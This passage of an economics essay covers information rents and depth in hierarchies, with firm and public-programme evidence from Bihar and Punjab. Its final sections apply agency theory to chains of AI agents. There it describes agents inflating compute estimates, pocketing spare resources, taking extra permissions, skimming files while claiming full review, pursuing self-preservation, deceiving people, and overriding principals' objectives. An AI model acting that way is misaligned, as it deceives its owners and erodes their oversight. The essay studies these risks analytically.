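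Van Zandt finds the same pattern in general. Faster change makes the best hierarchies smaller and moves more of their decisions to lower levels, while faster managers have the opposite effect. Delay limits the size of a firm that can keep adding tiers only when managers also have to be paid, because in a large enough firm the head office's decisions rest on such old information that they are worth less than the office costs.

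### Passing hard problems upward

In Luis Garicano's 2000 model, the upper tiers have a different job. Workers learn to solve common problems and pass the ones they can't solve to a specialist, who passes the hardest to someone above. Few people then need to learn to solve rare problems, but the specialists spend time listening to questions. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, call such organisations knowledge hierarchies because their structure responds to the cost of acquiring knowledge.

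In Garicano's model, hierarchies tend to have fewer layers when knowledge is cheaper to acquire and more layers when communication takes less time. A simple version shows why. Suppose 100 technicians each meet one fault a day, of which 80 are routine, 16 are unusual and 4 are rare. Nobody knows which kind a fault is before trying to fix it. Every technician can fix the routine ones. Training a person to fix unusual faults costs a certain amount per day, and training for rare faults costs the same again. A specialist earns £200 a day, and every question takes up some of her time even if she can't answer it.

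| Training, per person and kind of fault | Specialist's time per question | Cheapest number of tiers | Daily cost of training and specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | ¼ day | 3 | £1,800 |
| £20 | ¼ day | 2 | £1,200 |
| £1 | ¼ day | 1 | £200 |
| £60 | 6 days | 1 | £12,000 |
| £60 | 2 days | 2 | £8,080 |
| £60 | ¼ day | 3 | £1,560 |

When training costs £100, the firm has five specialists for unusual faults, who pass the rare ones to a sixth. At £20, it saves money by training five specialists for both unusual and rare faults, because no fault then needs two specialists. At £1, it trains all the technicians to fix everything. The last three rows vary how long a question takes. At six days, the firm avoids questions altogether, and as the time falls, it has more people ask them.

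Better information technology could make a firm flatter if it helps workers find answers themselves, as a searchable manual does, or taller if it makes it easier to ask someone else, as a good telephone line does.

### Putting rents and processing costs together

None of these processing theories includes information rents. Their managers pass on what they know and do as they are told, so an extra tier adds only wages and delay. In McAfee and McMillan's chains, intermediaries earn rents but contribute nothing. Mookherjee wrote in 2009 that nobody had combined theories of costly information processing with incentive problems, and that doing so would be a major step forward. Garicano and Prat similarly describe two parallel lines of research, although they review early efforts to bring them together.

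Later work has combined parts of the research on rents and communication in one model. Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2014), in *Mechanism Design with Communication Constraints*, find the best contracts when messages are costly and people pursue their own interests, without limiting the number of rounds of communication. They again conclude that the people who do the work should make the production decisions. Their 2008 paper shows how to separate the incentive problem from the communication problem. The principal first replaces each supplier's true cost with the virtual cost, which accounts for incentives. She then looks for the most profitable production plan that her communication system allows, as if everyone were honest. This method doesn't determine how many tiers a firm should have.

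Dessein and Holden (2021) do address the size of hierarchies, but their managers have a different motive. These managers enjoy power and hold on to decisions they should delegate, especially near the top. The stronger their preference for power, the smaller the best hierarchy, and firms may do better without their top managers. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2015) surveys how economists have applied knowledge hierarchies to wage inequality, the growth of firms and international trade.

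A full theory would derive both the rent and the contribution of each tier. Without one, we can still use the rents from McAfee and McMillan's model to calculate how much a tier must contribute to pay for itself.

### The break-even gain

Suppose q units of output are worth aq − q²/2 to the principal, so a is the value of the very first unit. The worker's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to Θ, and a is no greater than Θ. Each link doubles the virtual cost, as in the earlier examples. Through n links the principal therefore orders a − 2ⁿc units from a worker with cost c, and nothing if his cost exceeds a/2ⁿ. Her average profit is

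Π(n) = (1/Θ) ∫ ½(a − 2ⁿc)² dc, taken from 0 to a/2ⁿ,

which comes to

Π(n) = a³/(6·2ⁿ·Θ).

When a and Θ both equal 1, this gives the 1/12 from a direct contract and the 1/24 from a chain with one intermediary.

Adding a tier halves her profit unless the tier contributes something. Since profit is proportional to the cube of a, the value of the first unit, the tier breaks even if it multiplies a by the cube root of 2, an increase of about 26%. An intermediary might achieve this by finding a better use for the unit or delivering it sooner. The increase only offsets his rent and the reduced output, so he must add more if he has costs of his own.

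The chain's efficient depth then depends on how quickly the intermediaries' contributions shrink from one tier to the next. Suppose the first intermediary raises a by 60%, the second by 30% and the third by 15%. The table sets the principal's profit from a direct contract at 100.

| Intermediaries | Increase in a from the last one | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100 |
| 1 | 60% | 205 |
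| 2 | 30% | 225 |
| 3 | 15% | 171 |

The best chain has two intermediaries. A third would make the output more valuable, but by less than the required 26%, so the principal is better off without him.

An intermediary who cuts costs instead of raising value will find it harder to break even. Profit is inversely proportional to Θ, so he has to halve the worker's costs. That seems a lot to ask of someone who only passes on orders, though he might manage it by finding a much better supplier.

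An extra tier can pay for itself more easily by letting the principal take on more work. Suppose she has time for only ten contracts, and each job brings her £100 on average when she deals with the worker directly. With ten workers she earns £1,000. If she instead hires ten agencies that each manage ten workers, she has a hundred jobs at £50 each, or £5,000. A second tier of agencies would give her a thousand jobs at £25 each, or £25,000.

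On these assumptions, a tier pays for itself as long as each intermediary manages more than two of the parties below, and the hierarchy can grow without limit. This result depends on there being more jobs of equal value, on each job being a separate contract, and on the principal being unable to manage an eleventh contract herself. Still, it suggests that rents limit the size of a branching hierarchy much less than they limit the length of a chain that handles a single job.

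### Narrower costs and competing intermediaries

The 26% figure applies when the lowest possible cost is zero. If the lowest cost is higher, the gain has to be 26% of the margin between that cost and the value of the first unit. Suppose the school values its first lunch at £4 and the caterer's lowest possible cost is £3. The margin is £1, so an agency has to raise the value of a lunch by at most 26p, or 6.5%.

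A new link doesn't have to add as much if the school knows the caterer's costs more precisely. The next table shows how much each new link must add, in pence per lunch, if the margin before it is always £1.

| Range of the caterer's possible costs | Second link | Third link | Fourth link | Fifth link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £3.00 to £4.00 | 26p | 26p | 26p | 26p |
| £3.00 to £3.10 | 9p | 17p | 26p | 26p |
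| £3.00 to £3.01 | 1p | 2p | 4p | 8p |

When the range of costs is narrow, the first few links raise what the school pays but don't lead it to turn away any caterer, so a small improvement can cover the loss. As the chain grows, the virtual cost of the most expensive caterers eventually exceeds £4, and the required improvement returns to 26p. Better information about costs therefore allows more tiers, but until the chain reaches that length, each tier must add more than the one before.

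Competition between intermediaries can also reduce the value a tier must add, by an amount that depends on what they compete for. Suppose that several agencies each have their own caterer, with costs that are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the school buys through the cheapest agency. If the first lunch is worth 1 when the school buys directly from the cheapest of the same caterers, a tier of two agencies has to raise that value by about 24%, hardly less than before. With ten agencies, the tier has to raise it by only about 13%, because the cheapest of ten caterers usually has a cost near zero, and doubling such a small cost adds little.

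The effect is much larger if the agencies can all hire the same caterer. The school can offer half the value of the lunches to whichever agency delivers them. An agency that keeps part of this will lose the caterer to a rival that passes on more, so competition drives the agencies to pass on all of it. The caterer then makes as many lunches as she would under a direct contract, the school earns the same profit as it would under one, and the agencies earn no rent. The tier only has to cover its running costs. This works as long as the agencies bid against each other. If they agree to pass on only a quarter of the value and share the rest of the school's payment, the school again earns half its direct-contract profit and the 26% requirement returns.

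## Evidence from firms and public programmes

Rents are hard to measure because the people who earn them have reason to hide what their work costs. Profits, spending and prices are easier to measure and to compare between long and short hierarchies. But a firm with a long hierarchy may do badly because its managers collect rents, because orders get garbled on the way down, or because decisions come too late. Of these, only rents should show up as somebody's income, since garbled orders produce only waste and slow communication produces delay.

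### Size and profit in American manufacturing

Large manufacturers' share of US manufacturing employment fell from about 60% in 1979 to about 50% in 1994. In *Do Diseconomies of Scale Impact Firm Size and Performance?*, Canbäck, Samouel and Price (2006) took this decline as a sign that something limits the size of firms. They looked for the cause in 1998 data on 784 publicly traded manufacturers with sales above $500 million.

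In a 1975 book, Williamson listed four reasons why large firms become less efficient. Company accounts don't record any of them, so Canbäck and colleagues chose a stand-in for each and estimated how it related to growth and profitability. A figure of −0.5 in the table means that when a problem is one standard deviation worse (a measure of how much firms typically differ), growth or profitability is half a standard deviation lower, if the other factors stay the same.

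| Problem | Stand-in | Growth | Profitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees lose sight of the firm's purpose | Unit labour cost | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Senior managers become entrenched | Officers' years with the firm, and its age | −0.61* | −0.46 |
| The firm rewards merit poorly | Research spending as a share of sales | −0.06 | −0.37* |
| Messages get distorted between tiers | Number of tiers | +0.09 | −0.16 |

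Only the starred figures are statistically significant. Larger firms had more tiers, but the number of tiers was not clearly related to growth or profitability. Canbäck and colleagues note that this may be consistent with Mookherjee and Reichelstein's theory, in which the right contracts prevent extra tiers from causing any loss.

A finding that firms with more tiers earn more would also be consistent with theories in which depth is costly, as long as firms choose their depth well. In the earlier example from Williamson's model, the best seven-tier firm earned over a hundred times as much as the best three-tier firm because it lost less at each link. Either firm would lose money by adding a tier, even though someone comparing the two would conclude that tiers raise profits.

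The significant results are hard to interpret too. Companies generally deduct research spending from the same year's profit, so a firm that does a lot of research can look less profitable whatever its incentives. Old firms with long-serving officers may grow slowly because their industries are mature, or may keep the same officers because they aren't growing. Data from a single year can't separate these explanations, and none of the four stand-ins measures a rent.

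Canbäck and colleagues also suggest that the largest firms in the sample have reached the size at which average costs begin to rise. They base this partly on plots of cost against size that don't adjust for other differences between firms.

### Flatter firms

Following the same firms over time avoids some of these problems. In *The Flattening Firm*, Rajan and Wulf (2006) used job descriptions, reporting lines and pay records from surveys of more than 300 large American firms between 1986 and 1999. The number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose over this period, while the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell.

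Removing an intermediary saves his rent, so rents could explain why firms removed them. But a chief executive who can communicate more easily can oversee more people, and would need fewer tiers even if nobody earned a rent. The firms chose when to reorganise, and the surveys cover only the top of each firm, so the number of tiers between the division heads and the shop floor may have changed differently.

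It's also unclear whether flatter firms delegated more. Guadalupe, Li and Wulf (2012) found in *Who Lives in the C-Suite?* that the number of managers reporting to the chief executive had doubled since the mid-1980s, but that most of the increase came from functional managers, who run one activity, such as finance, for the whole firm, rather than general managers, who run a business within it. A chief executive who adds a head of finance may be taking decisions away from the divisions, even as the organisation chart gets flatter.

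Garicano's model allows a sharper test because it predicts that technologies for finding information and for communicating have opposite effects. Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen tested this in 2014 on American and European manufacturers. Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with software that gave them better information about the business, and workers had more autonomy in firms with computer-assisted design and manufacturing. Data networks, which make it easier to consult someone higher up, were associated with less autonomy for both. This supports theories in which tiers exist to process information. But the study measured autonomy and spans of control, not rents, so it can't show how much those tiers cost.

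### Cutting two tiers out of payment approval

In 2012 the Indian state of Bihar removed two tiers of officials from the approval of wage payments for a public works programme. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues studied the change as a randomised experiment in *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (2020). Their co-author Santhosh Mathew headed the state's rural development department at the time and helped design the reform.

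An Indian public programme guarantees each rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year. The central government pays for it, and local councils organise the work and hire the villagers. Under the old system, a council received money in advance and requested more when it ran out. Officials in the block, the next tier up, inspected the request and passed it to the district, which could authorise a transfer from the state. The request did not name the people who had worked. New money took three months to arrive on average, and after six months the typical council had entered only about 60% of its spending in the public database.

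Under the new system, the council entered each worker's name and pay in a payments database, which triggered an automatic transfer from the state. This shortened the chain of approvals from three links to one. The money had always gone straight from the state to the council, so the block and district officials lost only their power to hold it up.

They had apparently used that power. Council heads estimated that officials took between 21% and 30% of the programme's spending in informal "taxes". When Banerjee and colleagues surveyed households under the old system, the number who said they had worked was 59% of the number in the official records.

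The experiment covered 195 blocks with a population of 33 million. The state randomly assigned 69 of them to the new system, which ran from September 2012 to March 2013. A freeze on central funds and a strike disrupted the first few months, and by April only about 60% of the councils in the new system had used it to request money. Even so, councils in the 69 blocks spent 24% less than the others over the seven months, and 31% less from January to March, when the programme was running more normally.

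The official records also showed 13% fewer days of work, but the reform does not seem to have saved money by denying villagers jobs. In a survey of 9,670 households, people in the reformed blocks reported slightly more work than people elsewhere. About 3% of households in the other blocks had worked on the programme during those months, and the reform raised that share by 0.9 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise because so few households took part, but the survey rules out a fall in days worked anywhere near 13%. Surveyors who looked for the projects also found as many in the reformed blocks as elsewhere.

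Most of the missing work had therefore probably never taken place. Banerjee and colleagues compared the programme's records with a census of 34 million people to find "ghost workers", people whom the councils claimed to have paid but who did not exist. They estimate that the reform reduced the number of ghosts by 5%. That is too small to explain a 24% fall in spending by itself, but the method can't detect real villagers whom the councils listed for work they never did.

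Rent from ghost workers differs from the caterer's rent, which came from hidden costs. In Bihar, the state knew the daily wage but could not see how much work the villagers had done. The councils made money by exaggerating output, and the officials above them took a share for letting the claims through. The study is therefore more informative about collusion than about hidden costs.

### Fewer tiers or better checks

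The reform removed two tiers and gave auditors better information. No group of councils got one change without the other, so the experiment can't measure their separate effects.

Removing the tiers might even have increased theft. Suppose each ghost brings a council official 100 rupees, and the risk of getting caught costs him the equivalent of 5 rupees for the first ghost and, for each additional ghost, 10 rupees more than for the one before. If he keeps all the money, he invents ten ghosts. If his superiors take 30 rupees per ghost, he stops at seven. Their cut reduces theft in the same way that each intermediary's cut reduces work in McAfee and McMillan's chains.

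Banerjee and colleagues make this argument for a hierarchy in which only the official at the bottom can steal and everyone else takes a share of his gains. They contrast it with Benjamin Olken and Patrick Barron's study of truckers in the Indonesian province of Aceh, where each official can extort money independently, so removing one would reduce the total extorted.

The results suggest that better checks mattered more than fewer tiers. The number of people recorded as working fell by about 10%, but the number of days recorded per person did not fall. An auditor with an up-to-date list can easily check whether someone exists, but still has to rely on villagers' memories for how many days that person worked. If officials had only been responding to a change in their share of the money, there would be no obvious reason for only one kind of fraud to change. In the three months after the experiment,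 audits found irregularities in 10% of cases in the reformed blocks and 5% elsewhere. Since the reformed blocks seem to have had less fraud, auditors there were probably catching a larger share of it.

### Where the money had gone

Bihar required officials in the programme to declare their personal wealth, so this study, unlike the studies of firms, has a measure of who gained from the old system. Among block and council officials, the median value of cash, savings, jewellery and other movable assets was about 10% lower in the reformed blocks. A year later, the median for all their assets was between 14% and 19% lower.

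The officials reported these figures themselves, though lying in the declaration is a crime. Banerjee and colleagues argue that any misreporting should make the effect look smaller, because officials who expected closer scrutiny had more reason to declare everything.

District officials, whom the reform cut out completely, seem to have lost more. Their movable assets were about 40% lower than those of officials in districts outside the experiment. This comparison is weaker because the state randomised blocks within districts, not districts. However, the two groups had similar wealth the year before.

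Banerjee and colleagues calculate that officials' losses account for 83% of the fall in spending, and that district officials lost nearly as much as all the block and council officials combined. The calculation is rough, since the losses they give in rupees add up to about $10 million, while they put the programme's saving at about $6 million. Still, garbled messages or slow decisions do not easily explain such losses. Much of the missing money evidently became income for people in the hierarchy, including officials who only approved requests.

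Workers waited longer for their wages under the shorter chain. In the first months of the experiment, the wait was about 70 days in the other blocks, and the reform added another 46. Before the reform, councils could pay workers from their advances while a request went up the hierarchy. Now they had to enter the workers' details first, which for most councils meant a trip to the block office. They often put this off, and banks waited to process small payments until they had a large batch.

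The villagers therefore had little reason to defend the reform, and the officials who had lost money lobbied hard against it. The state cancelled it after seven months. The people in a tier that costs more than it adds may be able to stop the principal from removing it, whereas most theories of efficient depth assume that she removes it.

The central government received the savings, and by 2015 it had introduced a similar system across almost all of India that also sent wages directly to workers' bank accounts. Banerjee and colleagues compared districts that adopted it at different times and found that it reduced spending on labour by 19%, or 14% after allowing for each district's own trend. Spending was still lower several years later, so officials don't seem to have found a way around the system. There was no matching household survey, so the savings could include wages for real work that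 villagers lost.

A different reform, in the state of Andhra Pradesh, changed the last link in the chain, between the programme and the worker. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied it in 2016. Workers had to prove their identity with a biometric card to collect their wages, which made it harder for council and bank officials to collude in taking the money. Workers' incomes rose, but government spending did not change. In Bihar, by contrast, the checks limited what a council could claim, so the savings went to the government.

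### Monitors who delay purchases

In *The allocation of authority in organizations* (2021), Bandiera, Best and colleagues shifted authority between two tiers without removing either. They worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, where procurement officers buy supplies for public offices and monitors must approve the spending. The experiment covered 600 officers in 26 districts. Some officers received more authority at their monitors' expense, some could earn bonuses for getting good value, some received both, and the rest carried on as before.

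Officers with more authority paid 9% less for goods of the same quality, while bonuses alone had little effect on average. Extra authority helped most where monitors tended to leave approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses worked only where monitors didn't delay approvals, since paying an officer to find a lower price achieves little if someone else decides when the seller gets paid.

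In the models of supervision, a monitor makes the people below him work harder or report more honestly. In Punjab, relaxing control lowered prices, so the monitors must have added more to prices than they saved. Slow processing could explain this, since a supplier who expects to wait months for his money will charge more. But a monitor could also delay on purpose, to get a bribe for approving the purchase. Bandiera and colleagues can show that delay matters, but they can't tell from prices alone whether the monitors profited from it.

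VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the experiment for policymakers, concludes that elaborate checks before a purchase probably do more harm than good in many places, and suggests rigorous audits afterwards instead. Bihar's reform similarly removed prior approvals and made later audits easier. An official who can block a payment can demand something in return for approving it, even if he knows nothing useful, whereas an auditor who arrives later can only threaten to report what he finds.

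VoxDev also warns that the long-run effects could differ. If officers have more freedom to spend, the job may attract dishonest people. Taking power away from monitors might improve the pool of people who apply to be monitors. An experiment with officers already in their posts can't measure either effect.

### A direct test of compounding rents

None of these studies measures how the rent per unit of work changes as a principal adds tiers, so the doubling at each link in the earlier examples remains a theoretical prediction.

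A laboratory experiment could test this. The experimenter would give one player, the worker, a card showing a cost between 0 and 1, and send him the same order through one, two or three links. If everyone behaves as McAfee and McMillan assume, each added link should halve the chance of any output. Real players might do worse, because people in bargaining experiments often refuse offers they consider unfair, and the worker at the end of a long chain gets only a small share of what his output is worth.

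The experimenter could then change one condition at a time. Showing everyone the worker's card should eliminate the rents, but any losses from garbled messages or delay would remain. If the experimenter instead hid the card again and sold the positions in advance to intermediaries willing and able to bear the risk, output should return to its level under a direct contract. If it stayed low, the cause would be something other than the intermediaries' rents.

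## Whether chains of AI agents generate information rents

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that can take actions such as searching the web, editing files or placing orders. It can also pass work to other agents. Suppose the school asks an agent to find out why it spends so much on lunches. This agent asks a second to check the invoices, and the second asks a third to read the handwritten ones. The school is the principal, the first two agents are intermediaries, and the third is the worker.

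The chain has the same structure as the one from the school through two agencies to the caterer. The caterer earned a rent because she knew her costs and the school did not, she could keep any money left over, and she could turn down a price that was too low. An AI agent may differ from her on each point.

An AI agent can have private information about the cost of its work. That cost is mainly computing, which companies usually measure in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Suppose a school passes a job involving handwritten documents down a chain of AI agents, and the third agent finds out how hard the handwriting is. The others know only what it reports. The school may be able to look up how many tokens the third agent used, but not how many the job required.

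An AI agent normally receives no wage, so it has no money left over to keep. If it has no other use for spare tokens, it gains nothing by asking for more than it needs.

If the caterer had to accept every order, the school could pay her £3 a lunch and she would bear the loss when a lunch cost £4. The owner of an AI agent can usually put it to work without its agreement, and can switch to another model if it refuses. Refusing gives the agent bargaining power only if the replacements would refuse too.

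### One owner and shared aims

Suppose the school runs all three AI agents itself, and each of them pursues the school's aims. If the second agent asks the third how many tokens the handwriting will take, the third answers honestly without needing an information rent. The school's virtual cost then equals the true cost, however many tiers the answer passes through.

Such a chain can still suffer control loss, because an honest AI agent may misread an instruction or leave out a fact. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses the formula that Williamson assumed for firms, in which a fixed fraction γ of the signal gets through each link. Under this formula, passing a message along can only weaken it, so a longer chain is worthwhile only if the AI agents in the middle add evidence of their own, such as by searching or checking.

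Measuring γ requires experiments that lengthen the chain and keep everything else the same. Most experiments have varied the number of AI agents instead.

### Experiments with more AI agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. They compared a single AI agent with four kinds of team and tried to give every arrangement the same computing budget. The table shows the percentage of tasks each arrangement completed and the average number of turns it took.

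| Arrangement | Financial analysis | Planning | All six sets | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single AI agent | 35 | 57 | 47 | 7 |
| Separate AI agents, answers joined together | 55 | 17 | 37 | 11 |
| AI agents that debate as peers | 61 | 33 | 48 | 26 |
| Coordinator with AI agents below it | 63 | 28 | 46 | 28 |
| Coordinator, with some discussion among peers | 60 | 35 | 45 | 44 |

Teams of AI agents did well at financial analysis because one agent could read company filings while others looked into news and operations. They did badly at planning, where each step depends on the one before. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. In a team with a coordinator, one agent was assigned the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, but only the third agent's work was necessary.

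Averaged over all the tasks, teams did no better than a single AI agent. They tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, which Kim and colleagues consider their most robust finding. If it holds, teams will have less to add as models improve.

The coordinators caught some mistakes. On a measure of the extra work that errors caused, separate AI agents amplified errors 17-fold and teams with a coordinator 4.4-fold. The comparable figures for failed tasks were only about 1.1 to 1.3, so the effect on results was much smaller. In web research, the capability of the models doing the work also mattered more than that of the model coordinating it. That finding fits poorly with theories in which a weak manager spoils the work of everyone below.

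Kim and colleagues also varied the size of teams, up to nine AI agents, and one of the two models they tried did best with seven. But no team had more than one tier of coordinators, so the study tests the number and arrangement of agents but provides little evidence about depth.

Two other experiments compare an AI agent working alone with a chain of two. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, gave agents questions that they could either research themselves or pass to another agent. Delegation brought no consistent gain. When the answer depended on events after the model's training, delegation could make accuracy much worse, while the same model did much better when it used the search tools directly. One recurring problem was that the first agent distorted the question it passed on.

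*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that delegation helped in a different kind of work. In 1,200 runs, AI agents had to review collections of files, with instructions that either required or forbade using helpers. With helpers, they opened 97.3% of the files on average, compared with 86.9% without, and read 87.3% of the way through instead of 67%. A single agent apparently reached its limit or gave up before the end, so adding a link to the chain reduced the loss of information.

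### Experiments with longer chains

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested depth more directly. Each chain began with a brief containing twelve invented facts, such as who owned a task and when it was due. Six AI agents in turn read the previous message and restated the whole brief. Zeng tried five formats, from free prose to JSON, a standard layout with labelled fields.

With a strong model, at least 97% of the facts remained after all six links in every format. With a model small enough to run on a home computer, 61% to 82% remained. If the small model had lost the same share at every link, it would have kept 92% to 97% of the facts it received each time.

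The small model lost 20% of the facts when it first put the brief into JSON, but only about 1% at each later link. Someone who measured the first link and applied the formula would expect 26% of the facts to survive six links, but about 75% did. A fixed loss per tier therefore describes this chain poorly. Much of the loss came from translating the message into a new form, which a chain only has to do once if every tier uses the same form.

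Faithful copying also preserves mistakes. When Zeng replaced one name after the third link, the wrong name remained after the sixth in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. The replacement had no detectable effect on the other facts. Nothing in the message showed that the name was wrong, so no agent could have corrected it without looking elsewhere.

These AI agents only had to repeat what they read, and most work involves more than that. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), includes an experiment in which, according to Zeng, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. Zeng attributes this to the stages having to transform the information. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) similarly found that longer chains of translation distort a text more, though stricter instructions and less random output reduce the distortion.

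Instructions also explain part of Zeng's result, since every AI agent was told to pass on the complete brief. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reran an earlier experiment in which 15 AI agents passed on a rumour, but removed the instruction to be as accurate as possible. It concludes that this instruction produces the high fidelity in such experiments. That is a serious problem for research on how rumours spread, but less of one for an owner, who can give the same instruction.

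Errors can also build up without extra tiers. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, and even the best models corrupted a quarter of a document's content on average. The jobs varied in the length of the interaction but not in the number of tiers. An experiment on depth therefore has to hold the total work constant, or researchers may attribute to the chain errors that one AI agent would have made alone.

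### Short reports and access to the records

Some loss is unavoidable when AI agents send short reports, even if every word is true. Ao and colleagues analyse a coordinator that receives such reports and can go back to the original records at a cost.

For example, suppose two clinics each have one free appointment, with a number from 00 to 99, and a coordinator has to find out whether the numbers match. Each clinic's AI agent can send a single digit. If both send the first digit and the digits agree, the clinics could share any of ten numbers, and the coordinator may need ten yes-or-no checks of the records. If one sends the first digit and the other sends the second, they could share only one number, and two checks are enough. Both pairs of reports are equally short and accurate, but the first can require five times as many checks.

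Reasoning about the reports wouldn't replace the checks, because the reports don't contain the missing digits. A tier that only reviews the work of the tier below can correct bad reasoning, but it can't recover facts that the reports left out. This matters in long chains because the person or AI agent at the top sees only a summary of summaries. If they can easily reopen the records at the bottom, information lost in the middle does less harm.

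### AI agents with aims of their own

An AI agent that could use extra computing time for its own purposes would have a reason to exaggerate how much time a job needs. Suppose a job takes three or four hours of computing, with equal probability, and only the agent knows which. An owner who wants the job done in either case has to allow four hours. When the job takes three, the agent keeps the spare hour, which is an information rent even though no money changes hands.

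Intermediaries with aims of their own would increase the hours the owner has to allow. Suppose an intermediary can use any hours it doesn't pass on, but loses its whole allowance if the job fails. If it receives five hours, it can pass on four and keep one for certain, or pass on three and keep two half the time. Either way, it keeps one hour on average. With fewer than five, it does better to pass on three and let the harder jobs fail. The owner therefore has to allow five hours with one intermediary and, by the same reasoning, seven with two and eleven with three. The excess over three hours doubles at each link, as it did with the caterer's lunches.

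The owner could avoid this by seeing how many hours each AI agent passes on, which should be easier when the agents run on the owner's computers than in a chain of separate firms. But an AI agent might pursue its own aims during the spare hour and record the time as work on the job. To detect that, the owner would need to know how much computing the job required, which is the worker's private information.

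Charging an AI agent an advance fee would not reduce its information rent if the agent has no property, because it could not pay. Its liability is therefore limited even if no one grants it limited liability. However, an owner can retrain an AI agent or stop running it, which gives the owner more power than an employer has over a manager.

An AI agent could also take its rent as extra access. It might ask for access to the school's payroll when it needs only the invoices, and keep the extra permission for later. Or it might take its rent as slack, by skimming a file and claiming to have read it all.

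*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents acquire goals such as self-preservation and are willing to deceive people and other AI agents to achieve them. It argues that economists' theories of hidden information and conflicting aims are the best way to study this behavior, including when one AI agent delegates to another. An AI agent that tried to preserve itself could use computing time and permissions, but deception in a test doesn't show how much it would take from each job, or whether that amount would grow in longer chains.

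The experiment with file reviews shows how hard it is to identify a rent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* found that AI agents' reports on incomplete reviews were often still misleading when the agents had helpers. An agent that skips files may be shirking, or it may be making a mistake and gaining nothing from it. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by sometimes giving the agent another use for the tokens it saves. If it skips more files when it has that other use, it is behaving as the theory of rents predicts.

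### The debate over agency theory and AI

Economists and AI researchers have disagreed about how far the theory applies to AI. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) suggested that it could help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend. The paper drew on research into incomplete contracts, which do not cover every situation. A contract for peas, for example, might not mention rotten ones. An AI agent's instructions can have similar gaps, which can cause harm even if nobody has private information about costs.

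The economist Robin Hanson was more reassuring in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), a reply to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who feared that AI systems would pursue easily measured goals and seek influence until people lost control. Hanson took this to mean that more capable AI systems would extract such large rents that people would end up worse off. He could find no support for that in economics. Agents in the standard models are already perfectly rational, and their rents are usually modest. He suspected that a twelve-year-old monarch, for example, would do better with cleverer advisers, and argued that anyone who thinks AI is different should have to show why.

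The problem with this argument is that the standard models usually assume the principal is as clever as the agent. She may not see what the agent does, but she knows everything he could do and has allowed for it in the contract. The young monarch doesn't know everything an adviser could do, and a capable adviser might think of something the monarch would never think to forbid. Few models cover a principal who understands less than her agent, so the modest rents in the literature are weak evidence about that case. Most models also assume that a court will enforce the contract, which may not be true if the agent becomes powerful enough to ignore the court.

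Christiano's fear might come true without large rents. AI agents that each saved a small rent could gradually gain a great deal of influence, and the harm would come from how they used it later. Hanson accepts that AI systems that receive payment might accumulate most of the world's capital, but he treats this as a separate concern.

Hanson was writing about agency relations in general, but a rent that is small at one link can become large over many links. In the earlier example where most workers had costs near the top of the range, one link raised the virtual cost by only 11%, but ten links nearly tripled it. His argument would therefore be more persuasive for an AI agent that works directly for a person than for one at the end of a long chain.

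He also lists conditions that make agency problems worse, including when agents are unique and when they can easily coordinate. An owner can run many copies of an AI agent, so no single copy is hard to replace. But copies with the same aims might coordinate against the owner more easily than people would.

In a response under Hanson's post, Phelps and Ranson described a 2023 experiment in which AI agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. This suggests that conflicts of interest between AI agents and their principals can be real, but the models are old, and the task involved only one link of delegation, so it can't show whether rents compound.

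### Chains that cross owners

The premises are much easier to satisfy when different companies own the AI agents. Suppose the school buys its invoice checks from a software company, which pays a provider to use its language model. Each company knows its own costs, keeps its own profit and can refuse a job that doesn't pay. The rent goes to the companies, whatever the AI agents aim for, so a company could overcharge even if its AI agent is honest.

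In that case, whether the rents compound depends on the same conditions as in other chains of firms. A large provider may be able to absorb a loss, so a customer could ask it for a fixed price in advance. Competition between companies that can run the same model equally well would also keep rents down, as it did among agencies that could all hire the same caterer.

Much of the research on private information in these markets concerns billing. Providers normally charge a fixed price per token. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes the user as a principal and the provider as an agent who knows how many tokens the model generated, while the user sees only the text and the count the provider reports.

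The same text can be split into different numbers of tokens. In their example, a model answers a question with "Damascus", generated as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could claim that the model generated "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four. Suppose the price of a token is twice the cost of generating it. An honest provider then makes a profit equal to the price of one token, while a provider that claims four tokens makes three times that profit for the same answer.

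Overstating the token count resembles a caterer overstating her cost. But Artola Velasco and colleagues call it moral hazard, economists' term for hidden action, because the provider misreports what it did after the customer has agreed to the price. The customer also doesn't know the provider's true cost per token, so even with a correct count, the customer can't tell how much of the price is profit.

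### Tokens that the customer never sees

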